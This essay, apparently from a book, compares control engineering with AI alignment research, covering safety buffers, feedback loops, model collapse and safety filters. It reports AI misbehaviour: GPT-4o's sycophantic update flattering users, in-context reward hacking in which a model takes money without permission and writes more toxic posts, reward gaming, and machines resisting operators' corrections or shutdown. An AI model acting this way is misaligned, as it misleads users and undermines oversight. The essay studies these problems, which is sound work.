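Russell and colleagues point out that every proof about a machine has the form "if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour meets certain requirements." Such a proof can fail to protect people because the assumptions are false or the requirements are not what people want. Control engineers had worked on the problem of false assumptions since the 1970s. Alignment researchers cared about this problem too, but took most of their methods from outside control engineering.

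Amodei and colleagues use the term distributional shift for cases where a system receives data unlike its training data. They give the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings. It makes many mistakes on noisy recordings, often with high confidence. One remedy gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the new data. If only 10 of 1,000 training recordings feature an accent that half of the later users have, each of the 10 must count 50 times, so half of the total weight falls on those 10 recordings. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given recording stays the same. Amodei and colleagues warn that nobody can test this assumption, so the system could fail without anyone noticing.

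Shah and colleagues also discuss methods from econometrics that make fewer assumptions, and training on many kinds of data in the hope that the system will cope with a new kind. Training on varied data seems to be neither borrowed from control nor quite a reinvention of it. Unlike a proof in robust control, it covers only a sample of conditions, and a dangerous condition may lie between those sampled. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to show that the training covered enough situations. They also cite Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, who counted more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in a decade. Despite that work, an attacker with full access to an image classifier can still fool it easily.

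Alignment researchers borrowed reachability analysis from control engineering. Amodei and colleagues describe it as optimising performance while ensuring that a known, conservative controller can always bring the system back to safety. They suggest using it to limit side effects, explore safely and handle unfamiliar situations, and remark that nobody seemed to have combined it with methods for detecting them. Shah and colleagues recommend a "shield" that checks each action before the machine carries it out, much like control engineers' safety filters. Their example is an AI system for cooling data centres, which used a shield to stay within a safe operating range.

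Alignment researchers rediscovered at least one lesson that control engineers already knew, which is that doing nothing can cause harm. Amodei and colleagues considered judging a robot's side effects by comparing its actions with doing nothing, but they noticed that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box will drop it. A balanced broomstick likewise falls if its controller stops.

### Stepping back from the optimum

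The broomstick loop was safer with a gain well below the one that was best for its model. Alignment researchers reached a similar idea by thinking about goals, though the designer's mistake they had in mind was usually in the score rather than in the model of the plant, as it was for LQG. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for using bleach, because bleach use normally goes up with the amount of cleaning. A robot that maximises this reward will pour bleach down the drain. They suggest capping the reward, but point out that a cap doesn't stop a robot rewarded for seeing no mess from closing its eyes.

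In 2016 Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a more precise version, the quantilizer. It takes a range of actions people might ordinarily take, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top few per cent. Suppose one ordinary action in a million is disastrous, and the quantilizer picks from the top 1%. Even if a faulty score puts every disastrous action in that top 1%, they make up only one in 10,000 of the actions there. The risk is therefore at most 100 times the risk of picking an ordinary action at random, however bad the score is. A maximiser using the same score could choose a disastrous action every time.

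This is a guarantee against a stated kind of error, and robust control engineers would recognise the trade-off of giving up some performance to get it. But the guarantee covers only a single choice. A machine that makes 10,000 such choices, each with a risk of one in 10,000, has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Stability theory deals with this kind of accumulation over time, and the quantilizer has no feedback that would let it recover from a bad choice.

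### The safety buffer

AI companies came closest to a stability margin in their rules for testing new models. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, committed the company to stronger safeguards as its models became more capable, and included a "safety buffer". Shah and colleagues described such buffers as current practice in 2025. Developers can't test a model constantly while they train it, so it might become dangerous between two tests. They design the tests to give a warning before the model reaches a dangerous level, and measure the margin in months or in "effective compute", the amount of computation used to train the model, adjusted for improvements in method.

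The less often a developer tests, the larger the buffer has to be. Suppose the developer tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and the alarm goes off at a sixth of the dangerous level. In the worst case, the model is just below the alarm level at one test and has reached two thirds of the dangerous level by the next, so the developer is still warned before the model reaches that level. If the alarm went off only at a third of the dangerous level, the model could already be a third past it by the next test.

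In the version with the earlier alarm, the model can still grow by a factor of 1.5 after the late warning. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, the company has about three and a half months to prepare its safeguards. But that factor must also cover any error in the test. If the model is 1.25 times as far along as the test suggests, only a factor of 1.2 is left, or about seven weeks. If the test is wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more, the warning may come too late. As with gain and phase margins, a buffer that looks large enough for delay alone or error alone may be too small for both together.

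Large errors in such tests are plausible. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers raised a model's score on a computer security benchmark by up to 20 times, through changes such as giving it tools and letting it reason step by step. This figure can't go straight into the calculation, because a score isn't the same as effective compute, but it shows how badly a quick test can underestimate a model. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could argue that a system is safe, makes the same point. It says that developers who rely on a model's inability to do harm need a large "margin of safety", because later additions might make the model more capable.

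The safety buffer is best described as a partial reinvention of the control engineer's margin. Both allow for delay and measurement errors, but the buffer measures how far a model is from needing better safeguards, not how much could go wrong before those safeguards fail. Companies have offered less on that second quantity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that Google DeepMind gives more detail than other companies about what goes into its safety arguments, but states no numerical confidence level or safety margin for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

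Such a margin would help most where the case for safety rests on a model's limited abilities. Shah and colleagues thought this kind of argument appropriate for the models of 2025, but warned that it might soon stop applying. With a stated margin, readers would know how much more capable the models could become, or how many more dangerous actions the monitoring could miss, before the argument failed. They could compare one year's margin with the next, as engineers could compare the X-29's margin with its specification. Nobody yet knows how to calculate this margin for a language model, but even a rough estimate would give reviewers a specific figure to dispute.

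### Feedback and delay

Amodei and colleagues describe a feedback loop in online advertising. A program shows popular advertisements in larger type, which brings them more clicks and makes them look more popular. Whether the effect keeps growing depends on the loop's gain, which is the number of extra clicks that each extra click produces the following week. If 100 extra clicks in one week lead to 80 the next, and so on at the same rate, a lucky burst of 100 brings 500 in total and then fades. If they lead to 105, the burst grows until something else stops it. Amodei and colleagues classify the problem as a fault in the objective, a special case of a measure that stops working once somebody optimises it. That description is reasonable, but it doesn't lead readers to ask how large the gain is.

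One of their remedies is to train the reward function in advance and then keep it fixed, so that the machine's actions can't influence it. In control terms, this breaks the feedback loop. The drawback, as they note, is that the reward function can no longer learn from later events. A control engineer would usually try to keep the loop and lower its gain.

Hendrycks and colleagues take the danger of feedback more seriously. They describe the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated traders overreacted to unusual prices and to one another and wiped a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. They expect future systems to be more closely connected, with more feedback loops and more extreme events, and they ask researchers to build test environments in which a system's outputs change its surroundings. They don't propose a measure of how close such a system is to instability.

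Delay appears in these agendas mainly as a worry about human supervision, much like Wiener's in 1960. Amodei and colleagues note that a learning machine may act too fast for people to judge its actions. Shah and colleagues worry that AI could speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds it up further and leaves people "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. They propose having AI systems do more of the safety work, which would also speed up the correcting part of the loop.

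Yet the way Shah and colleagues divide up the risks leaves slow feedback loops out of their plan. They define a mistake as a sequence of outputs short enough that the surrounding society stays roughly constant. They count harms that build up over longer periods as structural risks, for which there is in principle "plenty of time" to act. They leave these risks to others with good reason, since such problems often need political solutions. But Wiener's factory owner also had plenty of time in principle, and he still learned of his mistake too late.

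### Adaptation

Control engineers learned to distrust quick adaptation. In the Rohrs example and in the X-15, a controller that changed its own gain to improve its loop made the loop less stable. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, want future methods to "improve a system's ability to adapt quickly", because nobody can anticipate everything during training. They recognise one danger, that an attacker might feed false data to a system while it adapts, but ordinary disturbances were enough to make adaptive controllers fail.

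Shah and colleagues list further training after release among the ways to make a model behave well in new situations. They leave "goal drift", a gradual change in what a system pursues, to future work. A control engineer would consider the two together, because in the Rohrs example the updates meant to improve the controller also made its gain drift. Whether anything similar happens in language models is an empirical question that the old proofs don't answer.

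MIRI's researchers used logic to study machines that change themselves. They asked whether a machine could prove that its successor would reason correctly. Gödel's theorem was an obstacle, because it implies that a consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove its own consistency. Adaptive control engineers asked a less ambitious question, whether certain quantities stay within bounds while the parameters change, and answered it only for simple plants with a known structure.

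Safe exploration is the exception to this neglect. Amodei and colleagues call it arguably the most studied of their five problems. In their examples, a person can learn about tigers by buying a book instead of a tiger, and a drone can experiment freely if it is high enough for somebody to rescue it. Safe exploration involves the same conflict between probing and caution that Feldbaum described, and some of the methods they cite come directly from control engineering.

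### Reasons for the neglect

The simplest excuse is that alignment researchers have no usable model of the plant, the system to be controlled. Russell and colleagues note that AI systems act in environments their designers only partly know, and that learning makes verification harder still. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, and they expect that software methods will not carry over to machine learning. Shah and colleagues thought it plausible in 2025 that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they preferred methods that fit into existing training over ones with better guarantees that might come too late.

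This is a good excuse for not using the theorems, but a weaker one for not measuring margins, because engineers can also find a margin by experiment. They can gradually weaken an actuator or delay a signal until the loop starts to oscillate. Alignment researchers could likewise make a monitor slower or less accurate by known amounts and record when it stops preventing harm. The results would be less reliable than for an aircraft, because a small change in wording can greatly alter a language model's behaviour, and the system may not degrade gradually before it fails.

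Eleven people wrote the first three agendas, and two of them, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, worked on both the second and third. The eleven listed affiliations with Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Stanford, Google and OpenAI, and none listed a control engineering group. The separate departments of the 1960s had produced researchers who knew different literatures. Affiliations are weak evidence of what someone has read, however, and the references to H-infinity control and reachability analysis show that some of them knew of relevant control research. The neglect was also mutual. Amodei and colleagues praise the engineers who verified the software that keeps American aircraft from colliding, but note that this community had done little work on modern machine learning.

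The most serious reason is that control engineering takes as given the goal that alignment has to find. A controller needs a reference, such as a temperature or a flight path, and the field's tools, from the gain margin to H-infinity control, concern how well and how safely a system follows it. If the reference is wrong, better control makes the result worse. For example, a cleaning robot whose reference is to see no mess can reduce its measured error to zero by closing its eyes. Its control loop may be stable, with generous margins, even though the office is still dirty.

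Robustness can even work against the people in charge. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a robot for any difference between the present state of the world and the initial one. This is essentially a regulator's cost function, and they rejected it because such a robot would also resist changes made by nature and by other people. The broomstick loop has the same problem. With a higher gain, a steady push moves the stick less, which helps against a draught but also weakens a correction by a person who has noticed that the stick is in the wrong place. Russell and colleagues accordingly list among the possible dangers "radical stabilization", in which a machine makes its surroundings suit it better and better.

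An engineer would reply that the person should change the reference instead of pushing the stick. That works for a broomstick because its controller can't stop anyone from changing the reference. The machine with the off switch can stop people from changing its reference, and it scores higher if it does. The theory of stability margins doesn't cover a controller that can block its operator or tamper with its own sensors, so alignment researchers were right to think they needed something new.

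Control theory takes the goal as given, but that doesn't fully explain why alignment researchers passed over it. Expected-utility theory also takes the goal as given, and they built much of their field on it. Alignment also includes problems other than specifying the goal. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, defines two of its five problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, as ones that remain when the designer has specified the objective correctly.

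The argument also applies best to a goal that people set once. If they expect to get it wrong and correct it as they go, they form a feedback loop with the machine, and the loop can be unstable even if everyone means well. Suppose a company finds that its model refuses 10 more requests per thousand than it should. With each release the company corrects for the full error, but its figures are always one release out of date. The error then goes 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and back to 10, so the model keeps alternating between refusing too much and too little. If the company corrects for only a quarter of the error each time, the error goes 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1, 1.9 and continues to shrink towards zero. Real models don't respond this neatly to training, but the company in this example knows exactly what it wants and still can't get it by making the full correction.

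## 2019 to 2026: AI systems that change the data and people they learn from

The company correcting its model's refusals alternates between too many and too few because each correction arrives after the error has changed. A feedback loop can also push in the same direction every time. Suppose a video site retrains its recommendation program every week, and each retraining adds 0.1 units of bias towards one kind of video. Retraining also reproduces earlier bias, because viewers click on what the site shows them and the program learns from those clicks. If the clicks bring back 0.9 times the previous week's bias, the total settles at 1.0 units, where the 0.1 added each week equals the 0.1 lost. If they bring back 1.1 times the previous week's bias, the total grows without limit.

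| Week | Bias if the loop passes on 0.9 | Bias if the loop passes on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 5.73 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 116 |

The two loops look much the same after three weeks, so the site's engineers can't easily tell which one they have by watching the bias. They could learn more by changing the recommendations for some viewers and measuring how much of the change shows up in their clicks. To think of this test, they need feedback awareness, which means treating a system and the people or data it affects as one loop instead of judging its outputs one at a time. Even the stable loop turns a weekly push of 0.1 into a lasting bias ten times as large.

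### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine learning theory long assumed that the data stay the same whatever the model predicts. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption and studied what they called performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the thing it predicts. If a video site predicts that a video will be popular, it displays the video prominently and more people watch it. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be empty, it sends drivers there and the road fills up.

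Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea back through economics. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, two years before he went to Dartmouth, Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome varies with the forecast without sudden jumps. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani reached the same result that year. For example, if a candidate would get 30% of the vote after a forecast of zero, and gains half a point for every point in the forecast, then a forecast of 60% comes true. But a forecast that would come true isn't necessarily stable, just as a broomstick balanced on its end isn't. The 1954 result leaves open whether a forecaster who keeps correcting the forecast will ever reach 60%.

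Perdomo and colleagues answered that question for a program that its owners keep retraining on the data its last version produced. Their condition involves three numbers. The first, ε, limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change. The second, β, limits how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the error that training minimises, and γ describes how sharply that error curves upwards around its lowest point. Retraining moves the parameters by at most β/γ for each unit of change in the data, so a full trip around the loop multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most

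εβ/γ

Retraining is guaranteed to settle if the population's sensitivity multiplied by β/γ is below 1. If β/γ is 2, a sensitivity of 0.45 gives 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.55 gives 1.1. Above 1 the guarantee no longer holds, although a particular system may still settle.

This is very close to the small-gain condition that control engineers had used since the 1960s, with the population as one part of the feedback loop and retraining as the other. Machine learning researchers reached it more than fifty years later, through economics, and performative prediction is one of the clearest reinventions in this history.

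A control engineer would probably suggest changing the model less at each retraining. This works well for traffic. Suppose that for every 100 extra cars a service predicts on a road, 120 drivers stay away. If the service predicts 100 cars too many and then uses the latest count as its next prediction, its errors go 100, −120, 144 and keep growing. If it averages the latest count with its old prediction, they go 100, −10, 1. Averaging does little for the video site whose loop passes on 1.1, because it only slows the growth from 10% to 5% a week. That site has to weaken the loop itself, for example by showing some videos at random. If half of the clicks it trained on came from randomly chosen videos, the loop would pass on only 0.55.

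Stability is also less of an achievement here than for an aircraft. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at such a point never contradict the model. Once the video site's bias settles at 1.0, the clicks confirm it every week, even though nine tenths of it came from the site's own past recommendations. They also distinguish learning, in which a model fits people as they are, from steering, in which it changes people to make them easier to predict. Both reduce the model's error, so a company that looks only at the error can't tell them apart.

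Amodei and colleagues had classed the self-reinforcing advertisement as an example of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops working once somebody optimises it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research since 2020, rejects the idea that performative prediction is merely Goodhart's law under another name. The theory is more specific because it gives engineers a number to estimate, though they need experiments on real users to estimate it. The basic version of the theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, however long people have been using it. Researchers have since relaxed that assumption, which matters a great deal for chatbots because people's habits may change over months.

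### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. It rates sample answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

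The update combined several changes, including new ways to use people's feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It presents this as an early assessment and doesn't publish the weights.

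A made-up example illustrates how easily this could happen. Suppose the primary signal takes 3 points off a flattering answer, while thumbs ratings add 5. If thumbs ratings have 30% of the total weight, a flattering answer loses 0.6 points overall, so training discourages flattery. If they have 40%, it gains 0.2 points, so training encourages flattery. The weight could rise from 30% by a quarter, to 37.5%, before training stopped discouraging flattery.

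OpenAI's standard evaluations of the finished update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were thinking more about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. The company gave the test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

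The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including users' feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million users a week.

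The two accounts describe one trip around a feedback loop, from people's ratings to a new model. Neither describes a second trip, in which ratings of the flattering model trained an even more flattering one, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The accounts therefore do not establish that there was a runaway loop. A bad sensor explains the episode just as well, since a thumbs-up records whether somebody liked an answer, and people often like to hear that they are right.

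Sycophancy could also have built up more slowly, over several versions. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the previous May, and *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, describes ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models. If each version slightly shifted people's expectations, the next set of ratings would have carried that shift into the following version. Testing this would require measuring sycophancy in every version, along with the ratings that went into the next. The accounts don't include these measurements.

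A control engineer would have varied the weight of the new signal and recorded where the behaviour changed, but that requires a measurement of sycophancy, which the release tests lacked. Without one, calculating a margin would not have helped. Awareness of feedback loops would have helped more directly. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had concentrated on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The plant, in an engineer's terms, had also changed since the tests were designed. OpenAI wrote in its second account that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier.

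The outer feedback loop, from the public back to the company, worked rather well. People could see the result, understood it, and could still go back to the old version, which were the conditions under which Wiener thought a wrong purpose was survivable. But going back could not undo what users had already done on the system's advice.

### Long acquaintance and single conversations

Experiments on repeated contact between people and AI have so far covered only parts of the feedback loop. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025) ran a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. People made slightly biased judgements, for example about whether a group of faces looked sad, and a program trained on those judgements exaggerated the bias. New participants who worked with the program then became more biased. These results are direct evidence that bias can grow when it passes from people to a program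 and back, but they don't show what would happen if the cycle repeated ten times.

Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but the participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study also looked only at how the chatbot affected people, and did not measure how their reactions would have changed the next version of ChatGPT.

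A feedback loop can form without retraining if a model sees the results of its own earlier outputs. Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt studied this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). Their work brought together two lines of research, since Steinhardt had worked on two of the early alignment agendas and Jagadeesan on performative prediction.

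In one experiment, a language model wrote social media posts, received feedback on how engaging they were, and tried to improve on them. Over successive rounds, the posts became more engaging and more toxic. In another experiment, models carried out tasks with simulated software tools that sometimes returned errors. For instance, a model that has to pay a bill from an account with too little money may get around the error by taking money from another account without permission. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and only the text it receives changes.

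Pan and colleagues concluded that tests on a fixed set of questions miss such behaviour, and recommended running more rounds, simulating more kinds of feedback and deliberately introducing errors. Control engineers would have agreed, since a bench test of the broomstick's controller can't show whether the stick will stay up. The researchers measured real feedback loops, but they simulated the audience and the tools, so any estimate of how quickly posts would become toxic with real readers is still an extrapolation.

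### Models trained on their own output

As people publish more AI-written text, later models learn from it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens over several generations of this. The researchers further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The trained model then wrote an artificial collection of the same size by continuing each passage of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) with 64 of its own. The researchers trained the next copy of OPT-125m on that collection, and so on. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

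The researchers measured the models' perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. When the models were trained without any of the original data, perplexity worsened from 20 to 28. It worsened only slightly when the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation. The models also went off topic. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation produced text about translation into more than 100 languages.

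When each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. If an expression occurs in one sentence in a thousand and a model writes a thousand sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. The next model then cannot learn it, and neither can any later one. Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. They proved that in a simple case, with samples of a fixed size and no new data, the variety eventually shrinks to nothing.

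Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that this setup throws away the old data at every step, whereas on the internet old text mostly stays where it is. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the error on real stories rose. When the new stories joined the old ones, the error stayed the same or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

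They also proved a version of the result for linear models, in which each generation fits a weighted sum to data that the previous one produced with random noise. The table gives each error as a multiple of the first generation's error.

| Generations | New data replace the old | Replaced, but each new set is larger | New data join the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
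| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

In the last column the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the tenth generation supplies only a tenth of the data and can move the model only a tenth as far as the first. Tsypkin studied shrinking steps like these in Moscow in the 1960s, and they have the same drawback here, since a model trained mostly on old text will be slow to follow changes in the language.

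The protection was weaker for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on 200,000 photographs of faces and kept the old pictures, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

Later papers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports evidence that mixing in a small, fixed share of real data is not enough to stop it. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. In the simplest loop, a training set with 10% real data passes on 0.9 of the past error, so if each generation adds a new error of 0.1, the total settles at 1.0. With 1% real data, it settles at 10. Neither case is collapse if the word means an error that grows forever, but both may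 be if it means a loss of model quality. *Position* (2025), a paper about these definitions, adds that a constant share of real data is sufficient for stability but not necessary. When data accumulate, the error stays bounded even though the real share falls towards zero.

Researchers mostly reached the answer without help from control theory, but they now ask an engineer's question. *Preventing Model Collapse* asks whether anyone can set a rigorous bound on how much human data a training loop needs, which amounts to asking for a stability margin.

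Researchers have measured model collapse in the laboratory, with small models and fixed training procedures, but have only inferred it for the internet as a whole. Leading models show no obvious sign of it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, describes fast progress in publicly available models. The developers of these models choose and filter training data instead of using whatever the last model wrote. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), a study of models that learn from programs they have written, shows that researchers still worry about what happens when a model also checks its own work.

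### Models that help build their successors

AI companies now use their models to do research on the next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports on this work inside the company. In October, OpenAI's agents (models that work through a task by themselves) completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent work a day, and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

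A success rate measures how capable the agents are, but the loop's behaviour depends on how much they speed up research. If a laboratory's work consisted entirely of such tasks, agents finished theirs instantly, and people did the rest at their old speed, a success rate of 23% would make the laboratory 1.3 times as fast, and 46% would make it 1.85 times as fast. The true speedup could be lower, because people have to check the agents' work and many research problems take far longer than four hours. It could also be higher, because agents can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for.

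Faster research must then produce better models, and better models must speed up research again. As with the video site's bias, the effect fades if the loop's gain is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The rise from 23% to 46% can't show which, because human ideas and more computing power also went into the newer models. OpenAI has measured what its agents can do, but it is only a reasonable inference that they are part of a loop that strengthens itself with each generation, and the loop's gain is uncertain.

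The answer may depend on the kind of research that agents can't yet do well. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an evaluation in which the leading agents struggled with such work. The paper calls its findings tentative, and the researchers plan to use a larger sample and newer models. They acknowledge that they are known for taking one side in the debate over self-improving AI, and say they recruited collaborators who don't all share their views.

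Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A plant that speeds up while its sensor gets worse would alarm a control engineer, whether or not the loop's gain has passed 1. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory, on the same weekend that OpenAI described how much faster its research had become.

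## 2024 to 2026: Proposals to bring control theory into alignment

Most safety checks on a chatbot assess one answer at a time, so they can miss harm that develops over several steps. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, which is harmless by itself, but the child takes a metal one and later puts it in the microwave. A chatbot that allowed for this would have specified a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

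Bajcsy and Fisac wrote one of several papers between 2024 and 2026 that proposed bringing control theory into alignment. They argue that an AI system should provide as much as it can of what people value, but must never take away what they need. They describe its conversation with a user as a game against an imaginary opponent, who picks the most damaging thing the user might plausibly do, much as in H-infinity control. A situation counts as safe if the AI has some way to avoid harm whatever the opponent picks.

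Suppose a shopping assistant must keep at least $300 in a user's bank account. It is considering a four-month subscription that costs $200 a month and cannot be cancelled. The subscription requires a starting balance of $1,100, or $1,500 if the user might also spend up to $100 a month. With $1,200 in the account, signing up would not break the rule immediately, but the user's spending could bring the balance below $300 in the fourth month, when the assistant could no longer prevent it. If the assistant had to allow for the user emptying the account, no balance would be high enough. The required balance therefore depends heavily on what the designers assume about the user's spending.

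Bajcsy and Fisac propose a safety filter for AI like the ones used for robots. A monitor checks whether each planned output would still leave a safe course of action, and a fallback policy takes over if it would not. They prove that the filter keeps the AI out of any state it would itself recognise as harmful, as long as the monitor predicts correctly, the conversation starts in a safe state and people stay within the assumed range of behaviour. The proof does not cover harm that the AI fails to recognise, and they point out that a chatbot may not detect that it has hurt somebody. They expect only statistical assurances of safety in the foreseeable future.

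They also expect those assurances to get stronger as AI models improve, because better models will predict people better. The proposal therefore leaves the two hardest parts, predicting people and recognising harm, to the same technology that it is meant to make safe.

### Perrier's ten layers

In a June 2025 position paper, Perrier tries to organise the whole subject. His "Alignment Control Stack" has ten layers, from physical hardware at the bottom to society at the top. Training is layer 5 and the model's outputs are layer 6. Each layer has its own measurements and ways to intervene, but faults can travel between layers. For instance, careless handling of the training data can undermine a good output filter. Perrier would like each layer to come with a guarantee for the one above it, such as a limit on how much it amplifies a disturbance. An engineer could then combine these limits, much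 as the small-gain condition does for the parts of a loop.

To illustrate the idea, he models training and outputs with two linear equations:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = cᵀw(t) + noise

Here w is the list of the model's weights, u is the change that training makes to them, and y is a score for the model's behaviour, such as its toxicity. The list c gives the contribution of each weight to the score. Because both equations are linear, Perrier can use LQG to calculate the best training rule. (Taken literally, his formula shrinks every weight towards zero, because he leaves the target out of it. Measuring the weights from their target values repairs this.)

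The linear assumption leaves out most of what makes training difficult. In these equations, a change to the weights has the same effect on behaviour whatever the prompt, and doubling the change doubles the effect. In a real network, a change that makes one answer safer can make another more dangerous. The equations also let the trainer choose any u, whereas real training follows the slope of an error on a batch of examples, which depends on the weights in a complicated way.

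The model also seems to treat the wrong quantity as unknown. Its Kalman filter estimates the weights from the behaviour score, but developers already know every weight. They don't know how the weights produce the behaviour, which is what c represents, and the model assumes c is known. Even if the weights were unknown, a single score would be a poor way to find them. If the score is the sum of two weights and equals 10, the weights could be 5 and 5, or 105 and −95, and further measurements of the same score would never show which.

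Perrier calls this a toy model. He answers the objection that language models are too complicated for such methods by arguing that stochastic and robust control exist to handle uncertain systems, and that approximate models can still yield useful safety bounds. This is true of aircraft, where engineers can limit how far the model might be from the real aircraft, but it's hard to see how they could do that for a linear model of a neural network's training. Doyle also showed in 1978 that the LQG optimum has no guaranteed stability margin even when the real plant is linear.

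*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) starts with the different meanings of "stable" in the two fields. Control engineers call a system stable if disturbances die out or stay bounded over time, while some machine learning researchers call a model stable if its predictions hold up when the data change. A fixed image classifier can meet the machine learning definition, but the engineering one doesn't apply because the classifier has no behaviour over time. Ullrich and colleagues want general definitions of stability, robustness and sensitivity that researchers can then make precise for each class of AI system. They call this programme "data control".

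Shared definitions would prevent some confusion, since a proof of one kind of stability doesn't establish the other. But Ullrich and colleagues also write that control systems can influence their surroundings, while AI systems are mostly exposed to theirs. This claim is hard to reconcile with recommendation programs, which change what their users watch.

### Steering a model while it writes

Other researchers have built filters and tried them on language models. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes the language model as the plant. One filter in the survey removes words that would take the text past a toxicity limit, and another method adds a single token to the start of every prompt. Researchers can also change the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that a layer produces for each token.

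In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) use a control barrier function to change a model's hidden state. They gave a model harmful requests, using nine known methods of getting around its safety training, and sorted the responses into safe and unsafe. For every token, they recorded the hidden state at the model's 20th layer. They counted all the tokens in an unsafe response as unsafe, including the harmless ones. They trained a small neural network to give each hidden state a score, b, which is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. An engineer could derive the balancing stick's barrier function from the stick's equation, but this one is learned entirely from examples.

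While the model writes, the filter checks the score at each token. If the score is negative, the filter looks for a change in the hidden state, u, that is as close as possible to the model's own change but satisfies

∇b · u ≥ −αb

The left side is how fast the score rises. When b is negative, the right side is positive, so an unsafe state has to improve, and it has to improve faster the worse it is. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, like a gain.

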